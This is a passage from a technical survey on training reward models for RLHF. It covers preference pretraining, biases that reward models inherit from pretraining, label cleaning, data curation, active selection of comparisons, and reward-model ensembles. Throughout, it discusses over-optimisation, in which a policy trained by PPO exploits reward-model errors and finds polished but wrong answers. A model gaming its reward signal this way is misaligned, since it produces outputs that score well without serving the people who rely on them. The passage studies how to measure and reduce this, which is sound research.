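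To measure the benefit, they fine-tuned on seven datasets: the human comparisons of Reddit summaries, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a described event, and five collections of moral judgements. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, preference pretraining clearly raised average accuracy for models above roughly 1 billion parameters but had no visible benefit for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs the large models gained less, as expected if preference pretraining improves label efficiency. The benefit also transferred between quite different kinds of text, such as from Wikipedia vandalism in pretraining to summary quality in fine-tuning.

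People wrote both texts in these pretraining pairs, but a reward model in RLHF mostly scores text from a language model. In a variant of the Reddit data, Askell and colleagues replaced the worse comment in each pair with a machine-written one. Pretraining on this version transferred much better to the event-continuation test and somewhat better to summaries, possibly because both of those datasets contain machine-written text. They also combined reward models pretrained on different data, which added only about 0.5% to accuracy on summaries.

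All these results are accuracies on held-out pairs. The team expected reinforcement learning to improve roughly in proportion to the reward model's accuracy, but did not test this.

### WorldPM: the same idea at larger scale

Four years later, *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, also used forum votes. It first compared sources by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. The Stack Exchange model scored 84.4% on RewardBench, a standard set of reward-model tests, against 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. Training on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3%. A model can apparently learn general preferences from a narrow subject, perhaps because voters on any board reward answers that are correct and to the point.

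They then trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, using each pair once. How much this helped depended on the test:

- On adversarial tests, where the worse response reads well but contains an error or misses the question, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size.
- On objective tests, such as mathematics and code, the 1.5-billion model did not improve on any, the 7-billion model improved on some, and the 72-billion model improved on all of them.
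- On subjective tests, which record the preferences of people or of GPT-4, more data did not help at any size, and the loss sometimes rose.

Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that style explains part of the subjective result. Early in training, the models' predictions followed answer length more closely than the voters' choices did. Accuracy on held-out pairs was 82% almost from the start when voters preferred the longer answer, but began at 57% and climbed slowly when they preferred the shorter one. As the models relied less on length, they agreed less with judges who like long answers.

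This can't be the whole explanation, because more pretraining also didn't help on HelpSteer2, whose trained annotators followed detailed guidelines. Correcting for length and formatting made hardly any difference there, though it made a large difference on the crowdsourced and GPT-4 labels. The team leaves open why more pretraining didn't help on HelpSteer2.

The more practical test used WorldPM as a starting point. The researchers fine-tuned models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on three preference datasets, with and without the forum stage. The table gives the average change in style-corrected accuracy across 18 reward-model tests, in percentage points.

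| Fine-tuning data | Comparisons | Gain at 7B | Gain at 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

(The percentages that Wang, Lin and colleagues report are relative. Their largest, 14%, is a rise from 60.75 to 69.30 on code at 72 billion parameters.)

As in 2021, the gain is largest with few labels. At 72 billion parameters, it almost disappears with 800,000 comparisons, and scores on seven of the 18 tests fell slightly. With 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2, the warm-started 72-billion model beat the ordinary one with 100,000 from UltraFeedback on all eight objective tests. The warm start may not explain all of that fourteenfold difference in labels, because the datasets also differ in quality. People labelled HelpSteer2, while GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback. The ordinary model with 800,000 comparisons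 still beat the warm-started one with 7,000 on seven of the eight tests.

Wang, Lin and colleagues also ran the comparison in reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned two 72-billion-parameter reward models on in-house preference data, one starting from WorldPM, and used each to train QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with GRPO. The policy trained with the WorldPM-based reward model scored higher on all five in-house benchmarks, by 1.1 points on open questions, 2.3 on mathematics, 4.6 on creative writing, 5.0 on following instructions and 7.9 on code. The gains on three public benchmarks were generally smaller, at 2.1 points on Arena Hard, 0.1 on AlpacaEval and 0.06 on the ten-point MT-Bench.

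Learned reward models now matter mainly for subjective qualities, but adding forum data helped least on tests of those qualities, a problem for the method that the team itself raises. The gain in creative writing under GRPO suggests that the subjective tests may understate the warm start's effect. However, a language model probably judged the creative-writing benchmark too, since the in-house tests follow Arena Hard's method.

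### Choosing the pretraining data, or doing without labels

Forum votes are plentiful but only loosely related to what a given team wants. The symbol experiment suggests that a closer match should transfer better, and Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *LRHP*, looked for closer matches in existing preference datasets. They trained a model on 849,000 pairs of responses to predict which response people had preferred, and used its internal state after reading a pair as a numerical summary of the preference in that pair. To build a reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness, they took a few thousand example pairs and picked the 80,000 pairs from other datasets with the most similar summaries. They trained the reward model on those 80,000 pairs, then fine-tuned it on the target data.

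With Llama-3-8B, this raised accuracy on helpfulness from 70.5% to 75.1% and on harmlessness from 71.8% to 75.8%. With Mistral-7B, the gains were 3.6 and 4.4 points. Random pairs from the same pool added less than a point on Llama and slightly lowered accuracy on helpfulness on Mistral, so most of the benefit came from choosing suitable pairs rather than from adding more data. Selecting 80,000 pairs worked better than selecting 100,000, presumably because the additional pairs matched less well. The method still requires suitable comparisons that somebody has already labelled.

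Other recent work pretrains reward models without any preference labels. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, start from the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

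Any reward thus describes how a target policy differs from the reference policy, so a network that can recognise differences between policies in general should need little further training to recognise the particular difference that people want.

POLAR samples two responses to a prompt from one language model and a third from another. The network reads two responses at a time and learns to give the pair from the same model a higher score than the mixed pair. This needs no human judgement, so only computing power limits the amount of data. For fine-tuning, people rank three responses to a prompt. The best becomes a reference answer, and the network learns to score the second-best as closer to it than the worst is.

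Dou and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter model, POLAR, beats the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM by an average of 5.8 points in predicting preferences. But POLAR compares each response with a reference answer, and WorldPM doesn't. The reference may account for much of the gap, so the result doesn't isolate the value of the starting weights. POLAR also needs a reference answer from a person or a strong model for every prompt in reinforcement learning. Another possible weakness is that two responses from the same model can share its phrasing without being equally good, so fine-tuning on rankings has to teach the network to distinguish quality from similar phrasing.

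*GRAM-R$^2$* (2025) uses the reward model to label extra training data for itself. In each of several rounds, the reward model predicts preferences for unlabelled pairs, a second model writes a justification for each prediction, and the reward model trains on the predictions and justifications. The aim is a reward model that needs little or no fine-tuning for a new task. The risk is that a confident mistake in one round becomes training data in the next.

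### Biases that come with the weights

If good features survive fine-tuning, unwanted ones may survive too. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for them by having reward models score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, Christian and colleagues had noticed that a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

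The new study tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of such questions, using word lists from psychology. Llama-based models ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "capability", higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based models gave higher ranks to words about communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". The difference was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. It also appears in the word probabilities of the language models that the reward models were built from, even before instruction tuning, so it almost certainly dates from pretraining.

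Christian and colleagues tested how long this gap lasts by training pairs of reward models, one from Llama 3.2 3B and one from Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. On a dataset of 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over about the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. On a different dataset, they varied the amount of training data from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. More data shrank the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of it. Reward models built on Qwen leaned towards communion even more than those built on Gemma, and for them 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap.

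A warm start is most attractive to a team with few labels, but these figures suggest that such a team's reward model will also keep most of the base model's leanings. The experiments used low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that restricts how far the weights can move, and training all the weights might remove more of the bias. But another group's reward models, trained with a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. Askell and colleagues' language-modelling loss has a similar purpose, so it might preserve such leanings along with the useful features, although nobody seems to have checked.

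An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal a bias like this, because few test pairs depend on whether love is better than freedom. Reinforcement learning can still amplify it. Suppose a reward model scores one of two equally good answers 0.1 higher because of its base model. At a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.05$, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{2}$, about 7.4. If the policy comes from the same base model, it may already favour that answer three to one, and the odds become about 22 to one. The KL penalty doesn't protect against this bias, because the reference policy shares it. Christian and colleagues infer such effects from the highest-scoring words, without training policies on these rewards, and most of their evidence concerns one-word answers, so it is unclear how much the bias would change a policy's longer responses.

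### Starting PPO's value network from the reward model

The reward model's weights can also initialise PPO's value network. Most of what this network has to predict is the reward model's score, so Huang and colleagues start it as a copy of the reward model, as Stiennon and colleagues did.

The copy is not a good value network at first. Reward-model training uses only the output at the final token, so the outputs at earlier tokens are arbitrary. In Huang and colleagues' models, they were almost always negative. For one response with a final score of 0.65, the output at the first token was −4.87. When PPO uses such low outputs as predictions, nearly every response scores much better than predicted. Huang and colleagues normalise PPO's learning signal in each batch to average zero, which cancels the part of this error that all tokens share. Training then corrects the rest, and the value network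 gradually becomes a reward model for partial responses.

The copy starts with a body that has already learned to pick out the features that drive the score. A value network that started from the plain supervised model would have to learn those features from PPO's own responses, and until it did, much of the signal to the policy would be noise. Huang and colleagues base their argument that the copy gives better early updates on Noukhovitch and colleagues (2023), which they also cite for a reduction in the policy's drift. A gain in rollout efficiency is plausible, but Huang and colleagues don't measure how many responses the copy saves.

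Copying the reward model's weights into the value network is useful only in PPO. GRPO and RLOO have no value network, so a better reward model can help them only through its scores. The copy also works only if the reward model and the policy use the same tokeniser, which usually rules out a reward model from another model family.

### Does a better start reduce over-optimisation?

There is good evidence that a warm start lets a reward model reach the same accuracy with fewer labels, at least for large models with small datasets. Reducing over-optimisation would be a more valuable benefit, but the evidence for it is indirect.

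Wang, Gan and colleagues come closest, because they used PPO. GPT-4 compared the resulting policies' responses with the supervised model's, and the reward models with well-matched pretraining data produced better policies than the alternatives on both Llama and Mistral. The GRPO result for WorldPM is consistent with this. But both results compare finished policies, and a policy can finish ahead because its reward model gave better guidance from the first step, even if quality peaked just as early and then fell just as fast. In Gao and colleagues' curves, a higher end point could come from a larger $\alpha$, which means faster initial improvement, or from a smaller $\beta$, which means more resistance to over-optimisation.

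PPO tends to find polished but wrong answers, which makes WorldPM's adversarial tests relevant. With 7,000 comparisons, the warm start raised accuracy on OffsetBias, a set of such answers, from 78.9% to 86.6% at 7 billion parameters and from 83.1% to 89.8% at 72 billion. With 800,000 comparisons, it did not improve the larger model's accuracy. However, researchers wrote this fixed set of examples in advance, while PPO searches for whatever errors remain. Wang, Lin and colleagues also used their fine-tuned reward models for best-of-64 sampling and mostly found improvements, but this sampling drifts only 3.2 nats from the starting policy.

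Calibration results also hint that pretraining helps. PPO responds to the size of a score difference as well as its sign, so it matters whether people are more likely to agree with the reward model's preference when the difference is large. Askell and colleagues found that, after pretraining on Stack Exchange, all but the smallest of their reward models for summaries were very well calibrated. Huang and colleagues' reward models, which skipped that stage, were not. However, Askell and colleagues tested on pairs from the same pool as the training data, whereas Huang and colleagues' validation set contained many unfamiliar pairings of policies. This difference in test data alone could explain the difference in calibration.

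A more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained policies with RLOO using two reward models. The one with 82.4% accuracy on RM-Bench produced a policy that scored 69.8 on Arena Hard, while the one with 79.9% accuracy produced a policy that scored 87.0.

Gao and colleagues' gold-reward design could settle the question with fairly few resources. One would train two proxy reward models of the same size on the same comparisons, one starting from the supervised model and the other from a preference-pretrained model. One would then run PPO against each with several seeds and compare where the gold score peaks and how fast it then falls. The two value networks would need identical starting weights, because copying each from its own reward model, as is usual, would also make the policies learn at different speeds. A later peak could then come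 from either the reward model or the value network's starting weights.

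## Getting more from a limited number of preference labels

A warm start reduces the number of comparisons a reward model needs, but labels are still expensive. Adding more improves accuracy slowly and also reduces over-optimisation. A team with a fixed budget can get more from it by repairing the labels it already has, filtering the millions of comparisons others have published, or choosing more carefully which pairs to send to labellers.

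### Finding the wrong labels

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for wrong labels in HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic with about 170,000 comparisons of an assistant's responses. Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowd workers who labelled it only about 63% of the time. The team trained ten 7-billion-parameter reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders. They then calculated a preference strength for each pair, which is the average amount by which the ten models scored the labeller's choice above the alternative:

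$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big(r_m(x, y_w) - r_m(x, y_l)\big).$$

Each term is a difference between two scores from the same model, so the models' arbitrary zero points cancel. A negative strength means the models on average score the rejected response above the preferred one, even though they trained on that label. This can happen because wrong labels are a minority, and what the models learn from the other comparisons outweighs them. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative strength.

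The strength was 9.16 for a pair in which one response refused to give a singer's home address and the other supplied one. It was 0.003 for a pair in which both responses to a request for a running routine asked what kind the user wanted. As a check, GPT-4 relabelled the validation pairs and agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of pairs near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest.

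The team also sorted the training data by preference strength, split it into ten equal slices and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two lowest slices did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing, so roughly 40% of the labels weren't useful on their own. The top slice didn't produce the best model, because its model quickly fitted the easy pairs using surface patterns.

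This kind of voting can find only errors that go against the general pattern of the data. If labellers consistently favour long answers, all ten models will learn to do the same. A correct label for a good short answer will then look like a mistake, and flipping that label would strengthen the bias.

### Flipping, softening or dropping them

Flipping and softening are two settings of one loss. Write $d$ for the score of the labeller's choice minus the score of the alternative. Label smoothing trains on

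$$\text{loss} = -(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(d) - \alpha\log\sigma(-d).$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the ordinary loss, and setting $\alpha = 1$ flips the label. For values in between, the slope of the loss is $\sigma(d) - (1-\alpha)$, so the loss is smallest at $d = \log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, training stops widening the gap at about 2.2. The ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so a wrong label can keep distorting the scores.

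Wang, Zheng and colleagues also tried an adaptive margin, which replaces $d$ with $d - \hat\mu$, so that pairs with a strong preference need a larger gap before their loss becomes small. (Their printed formula has $\hat\mu$ outside the $\sigma$, where it would have no effect on training, so this is presumably a misprint.)

Flipping the labels in the two lowest slices turned them into useful training data. Softening those labels also limited the damage, but it made almost no difference on the ambiguous pairs. The team tested dropping labels only by training reward models on subsets of the data. When they left out the wrong labels, validation accuracy no longer fell as training went on.

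They then trained policies with PPO, deliberately without a KL penalty. KL divergence rose quickly and erratically late in training with the ordinary reward model and with one that used only the margin, but it rose steadily with the three reward models that flipped or softened suspect labels. GPT-4 comparisons of the finished policies showed clear improvements over the ordinary reward model on harmful prompts, but smaller ones on requests for help.

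This is some of the more direct evidence that cleaner labels help PPO, but it doesn't measure over-optimisation. The steady rise in KL shows that training was stable, but quality could still have peaked early and then fallen. Each comparison used only 100 prompts, so the standard error of a win rate is up to 5 percentage points. The team did not run PPO on a reward model trained without the suspect labels.

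Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared dropping suspect labels with flipping them as part of a test of 13 cleaning methods. They trained Llama-3-8B policies with DPO, which needs no reward model, and scored the responses with a separate gold reward model. The table shows the average gold score for two ways of finding suspect labels. The reward-gap method is the one from Wang, Zheng and colleagues, using eight models, and the committee method takes a majority vote of six publicly available reward models.

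| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Reward gap, dropped | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flipped | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Committee, dropped | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee, flipped | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Dropping suspect labels gave a higher gold score than flipping them in 16 of the 20 cases where Yeh and Li tried both. Dropping by committee vote was the only one of the 13 methods to beat uncleaned data on all four datasets. But the committee's members had trained on other preference data, so this method relies on labels from outside the dataset being cleaned.

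Whether flipping helps depends on how often the flagged labels are wrong. Judged by GPT-4's relabelling, flipping the 500 weakest pairs would make about 84% of them correct, while flipping pairs near zero would make their labels slightly less accurate. Dropping the flagged pairs is safer when the flags are unreliable, since it only loses data.

The DPO results may also exaggerate the harm from flipping. Yeh and Li first trained each policy to imitate the preferred responses in its cleaned dataset, so a mistaken flip made the policy imitate the worse response. In PPO, a mistaken flip reaches the policy only through the reward model's scores. (Combining several reward models is another defence against bad labels, and researchers have tested it with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong.)

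### Curation against volume

Public preference data is plentiful, but much of it has unchecked labels from language models. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million pairs, mostly from more than 40 public sources, and kept 26 million.

The work began with eight rounds on about a million pairs. In each round, the team trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it on pairs that people had verified. For each verified pair, they then retrieved eight similar unverified pairs if the reward model had ranked it wrongly, or $8(1-p)$, rounded up, if the model had given the correct answer a probability $p$ above one half. A verified pair at 0.6 therefore led to four new pairs, and one at 0.9 led to one. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-verified examples in their prompts, and the team combined their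 votes.

The remaining tens of millions of pairs went through an automatic filter. A pair passed if its published label agreed with a reward model trained only on human-verified labels, and also with either the best reward model so far or the language-model judges.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters. An experimental version that added flipped pairs from the 14 million rejects reached 88.6. Flipping worked here because the filter was accurate. People agreed with 92% of a sample of its flips, compared with only 57% and 61% when two older reward models were used as the filter.

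The team repeated the eight rounds on an earlier collection of 16 million pairs to separate the effect of curation from the effect of data volume. The table gives the average benchmark score.

| Training data | Seed data | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Uncurated pairs | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and the best reward model, without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
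| The same, plus rejected pairs with labels flipped | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs produced a model no better than the initial seed model. In a separate test, a reward model trained on all the popular public datasets combined scored 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset. WorldPM did benefit from uncurated forum pairs, but only as pretraining before a normal fine-tuning stage.

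Most of the gain from curation came from people. In a single round, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to the seed model's score, while human filtering added 2.3. Putting human-verified examples in the language models' prompts improved their filtering by 0.9 points. The gain also depended on how carefully people worked. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer to that prompt required, and to 3.2 with the full protocol, which had them look up facts and get code run. A team with a fixed budget may therefore do better to collect fewer labels and spend more time on each.

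Liu, Zeng and colleagues also trained policies by reinforcement learning, though they don't name the algorithm when describing the experiment. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B, the policy trained with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, against 34.4 with the team's older 27-billion-parameter reward model. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were 52.3 with the new reward model and 49.0 with the older one. As with WorldPM, these scores come from finished policies, so they don't show whether over-optimisation set in later.

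### Self-training on unlabelled pairs

A reward model can also label new pairs for itself, as in *GRAM-R$^2$*. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, trained a model on a small labelled set, then added its predictions for unlabelled pairs where its confidence was at least 80%. The threshold is necessary because a model trained on all its predictions would only learn to repeat them.

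Llama-3-8B scored 68.8% on RewardBench when trained on one sixteenth of the labels in a dataset of about 700,000 pairs. Three rounds of self-training raised this to 84.2%, close to the 86.2% it reached with every label. Gemma-2B started with a quarter of the labels and rose from 52.4% to 62.5%, compared with 65.8% with all of them. These experiments measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not train a policy. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) follows a similar procedure and then trains a policy with PPO.

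The Skywork results are less encouraging for automatic labelling, since filtering without human guidance levelled off at about 74 points. RewardBench scores may also overstate how well the method works. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that gains on RewardBench above about 80% did not reliably carry over to newer tests.

### Choosing which comparisons to buy

In active learning, a developer uses the current reward model to decide which pairs people should label next. The model's predictions can be uncertain for two different reasons, which complicates the obvious approach of choosing the pairs with the least certain predictions.

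Suppose ten reward models all give the first of two responses a 50% chance of winning. Because they agree that the pair is evenly matched, they will learn little from another label. If five models instead give it 90% and five give it 10%, the average is still 50%, but some of them must be wrong, and a label will help to show which. The variance of the ten predictions is 0 in the first case and 0.16 in the second. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. A single model's prediction of 50% could reflect either kind, so a developer who relies on one model may pay to label many ambiguous pairs like those from which Wang, Zheng and colleagues' reward models learned almost nothing.

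Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether ensemble disagreement can be used to choose better pairs to label. They used Stiennon and colleagues' human comparisons of Reddit summaries and a 417-million-parameter language model. The ensemble members started from the same pretrained weights, but each had its own randomly initialised output layer and trained on its own random half of the labels. The algorithm repeatedly drew 16 comparisons and revealed the label of one, until it had 4,096 labels.

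They tried four ways of picking that comparison: at random, by the highest variance among the ensemble members, by the prediction closest to 50%, and by Thompson sampling, which picks a member at random and takes the comparison containing the response that member scores highest. Over five training seeds, no method significantly beat random selection in test accuracy.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with ones drawn from a reward model trained on the full dataset. They knew the correct probability for every pair, so they could measure each ensemble's error exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variation in error. They suspect the members were too alike because all came from one pretrained model.

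The experiment also left little room for any method to outperform the others, because a model of this size reached only 61.8% accuracy even when trained on all 92,858 comparisons. Gleave and Irving did not train a policy.

### Efficient exploration

Two years later, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind reported a large reduction in the number of preference labels needed in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. They froze the body of Gemini Nano, a small language model, and trained ten small scoring heads on top of it. A penalty held each head near its own random starting weights, so the heads stayed different from one another. For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, and the algorithm chose two for comparison. After every 32 comparisons, the researchers trained the heads on the new labels.

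The most successful rule was double Thompson sampling. It picks a head at random and takes the response that this head scores highest, then does the same with another head. If both heads score the same response highest, it draws again, up to 30 times, before choosing the second response at random. Both responses therefore have some chance of being the best of the 100. A response that one head badly overrates is likely to be selected for labelling, and the label then corrects the error. PPO exploits such errors, so the rule might reduce over-optimisation, though the team did not test this.

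Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 labels to match the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000. The labels came from a simulated rater, a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro. The team measured performance by best-of-100 sampling, which drifts only 3.6 nats from the starting model, and did not train a policy.

The same group has since trained policies this way. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO without clipping. They updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the algorithm chose the pair on which an ensemble of 100 heads disagreed most about the winner.

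With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000 labels, all on responses from the initial policy. Part of this tenfold gain comes from labelling new responses as the policy changes, not from active selection, because the same online training with randomly chosen pairs also clearly beat ordinary RLHF.

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would achieve what otherwise takes a billion. They got this figure by extending two fitted curves far beyond their data, which included only 200,000 training prompts. A simulated rater, this time built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, both supplied the labels and judged the finished policies.

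Part of the improvement comes from a small change that prevents the collapse seen in earlier online methods after enough training. In the basic update, if the reward model gives one response a 70% chance of beating the other, training gives the first a weight of 0.2 and the second a weight of −0.2, which makes the first more likely and the second less likely. The team adds a small positive constant to both weights, so a constant of 0.05 would change them to 0.25 and −0.15.

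Other recent work is divided on whether active selection helps. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves a limit on the number of labels its selection method needs, and reports better reward-model accuracy and best-of-n results than earlier methods. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained policies of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO. Their active method raised win rates no more than random selection did, and took about 20 times as long per update. It did prevent some collapses in the weakest model. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with one safety judge, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points under random selection, with very large variation between runs, but stayed level under active selection.

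### Why the results on active selection conflict

The experiments differ in what the algorithm could choose from. Gleave and Irving could only pick among existing pairs of summaries, and they warned that this might understate the benefit. Dwaracherla and colleagues could form 4,950 pairs from the 100 responses to each prompt. A wide choice is not enough by itself, because Oh and colleagues also generated fresh responses. But their method chose the prompts on which the policy's responses varied most, then the pairs with the largest difference in the policy's implied reward, rather than using ensemble disagreement. The policy already ranks those pairs confidently, so labelling them may have added little.

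The measure of success probably matters more. Gleave and Irving measured accuracy on typical pairs, whereas Dwaracherla and colleagues measured the quality of the response that the reward model scored highest out of 100. Double Thompson sampling suits the second measure because it concentrates labels on responses likely to score highest. Dwaracherla and colleagues also tried choosing the pair with the highest variance, much as Gleave and Irving had. That rule did well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, perhaps because it used labels on responses that were already clearly poor. Uncertainty estimates still helped, since a rule that favoured high-scoring responses without using those estimates also did worse than double Thompson sampling.

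Gleave and Irving's explanation, that their ensemble members had too much in common, cannot be complete. The DeepMind heads have even more in common because they share an entire frozen body, yet their disagreement was useful. Perhaps the penalty keeps the heads' predictions different where the labels don't determine the answer, while full fine-tuning may let the members drift towards the same answer.

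The source of the labels differs too. The DeepMind experiments used simulated raters, each following a single scoring function with random noise that fitted the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Real labellers disagree in less regular ways. This could reduce the savings in practice, and neither DeepMind experiment collected new comparisons from people. Human noise cannot fully explain the negative result, however, because Gleave and Irving found the same weak link between ensemble disagreement and error with simulated labels.

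## Training an ensemble and combining its scores

Teams that clean or buy labels use disagreement between reward models to find wrong labels or to choose the next pairs to label. Disagreement can also help protect the policy during PPO. If one reward model badly overrates a response, others trained separately may not, so combining their scores should leave fewer errors for PPO to exploit.

Reward models with similar accuracy can still disagree considerably. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) trained 25 reward models of 3 billion parameters on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Their accuracy on held-out pairs averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed gave their highest score to the same summary out of 64 just 43% of the time. On average, a model gave its top-ranked summary a score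 of 2.88, while other models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights gave that summary 2.63, so part of the winning score came from chance effects of a single training run.

### The procedure

The simplest kind of ensemble is the fine-tune ensemble, whose members share one pretrained model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, were the first to test whether ensembles reduce over-optimisation in language-model RLHF. The full procedure has five steps:

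1. Copy the supervised fine-tuned model $k$ times and give each copy its own randomly initialised output layer.
2. Train every copy on the same comparisons with the same settings but a different random seed, which also changes the order of the data.
3. Put the members' scores on a common scale.
4. During PPO, score each response with all $k$ members and combine the scores with an aggregation rule.
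5. Subtract the KL penalty from the combined score and update the policy as usual.

Gleave and Irving had trained each ensemble member on a random half of the comparisons. Coste and colleagues trained every member on all of them, because training on fewer makes each member worse.

An ensemble needs no extra labels, but it does need extra computing. Five members require five fine-tuning runs and five scores for every response, and PPO has to keep eight networks in memory instead of four. (Small adapters and weight averaging can reduce this cost.)

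### Five aggregation rules

Suppose five members score two responses to the same prompt. Response A gets 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 2.0 and 2.0, while response B gets 5.0, 1.5, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.5. Four of the five members rate A higher, and the first member probably overrates B. The table shows how the common rules combine these scores, with $\bar r$ for the mean and $s^2$ for the variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

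| Rule | Formula | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\bar r$ | 2.000 | 2.200 | B |
| Median | middle score | 2.000 | 1.500 | A |
| Minimum | $\min_i r_i$ | 1.900 | 1.400 | A |
| Mean minus standard deviation | $\bar r - s$ | 1.937 | 0.799 | A |
| Mean minus variance, $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\bar r - \lambda s^2$ | 1.998 | 1.218 | A |
| Mean minus variance, $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\bar r - \lambda s^2$ | 2.000 | 2.004 | B |

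The mean offers only partial protection, because a large enough error in one member can still determine the result. The median is robust to a single extreme score in either direction. The minimum and the two rules that subtract a penalty are conservative, meaning they lower a response's reward when the members disagree about it. Coste and colleagues tested the mean, minimum and variance rule, while Eisenstein and colleagues tested the mean, median, minimum and mean minus the standard deviation.

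In the variance rule, $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The two responses here tie at $\lambda = 0.102$, so $\lambda = 0.1$ is slightly too small to put A ahead. Some variance formulas divide by $k-1$ instead of $k$, which raises B's variance from 1.96 to 2.46 and makes A the winner at $\lambda = 0.1$. Doubling every score also makes A the winner, because it doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. A value of $\lambda$ that suits one set of reward models may therefore be wrong for another set whose scores are more spread out. Subtracting the standard deviation instead avoids this problem, because the standard deviation doubles along with the mean.

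### Putting the scores on a common scale

These rules make sense only if a score of 2.0 means roughly the same thing from every member, and ordinary training does not ensure this. Comparisons fix only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so a member's Bradley–Terry loss stays the same if a constant is added to all its scores for that prompt. The constant can differ across prompts and members. Two members could therefore rank the responses to each prompt identically, yet one could score ten points higher than the other on the first prompt and ten points lower on the second.

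Suppose the first member's constant for the prompt in the example is 5 lower. Its scores for A and B change from 2.0 and 5.0 to −3.0 and 0.0, but its predictions about people's choices stay the same. The mean falls by 1.0 for both responses, so B still leads by 0.2. But the minimum is now the first member's score for both responses, −3.0 for A and 0.0 for B, and that member overrates B. The variance rule fails too. A's variance rises from 0.004 to 4.004, although no member's predictions have changed, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ the combined scores are −1.00 for A and 1.02 for B.

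The median still ranks A above B in this example, but with other constants it might take A's score from one member and B's from another, which would make the comparison meaningless. Only the mean avoids this problem, because the average of the members' constants is the same for every response to a prompt and cancels when PPO or best-of-n compares responses.

Eisenstein and colleagues remove this freedom by adding a small penalty to the training loss:

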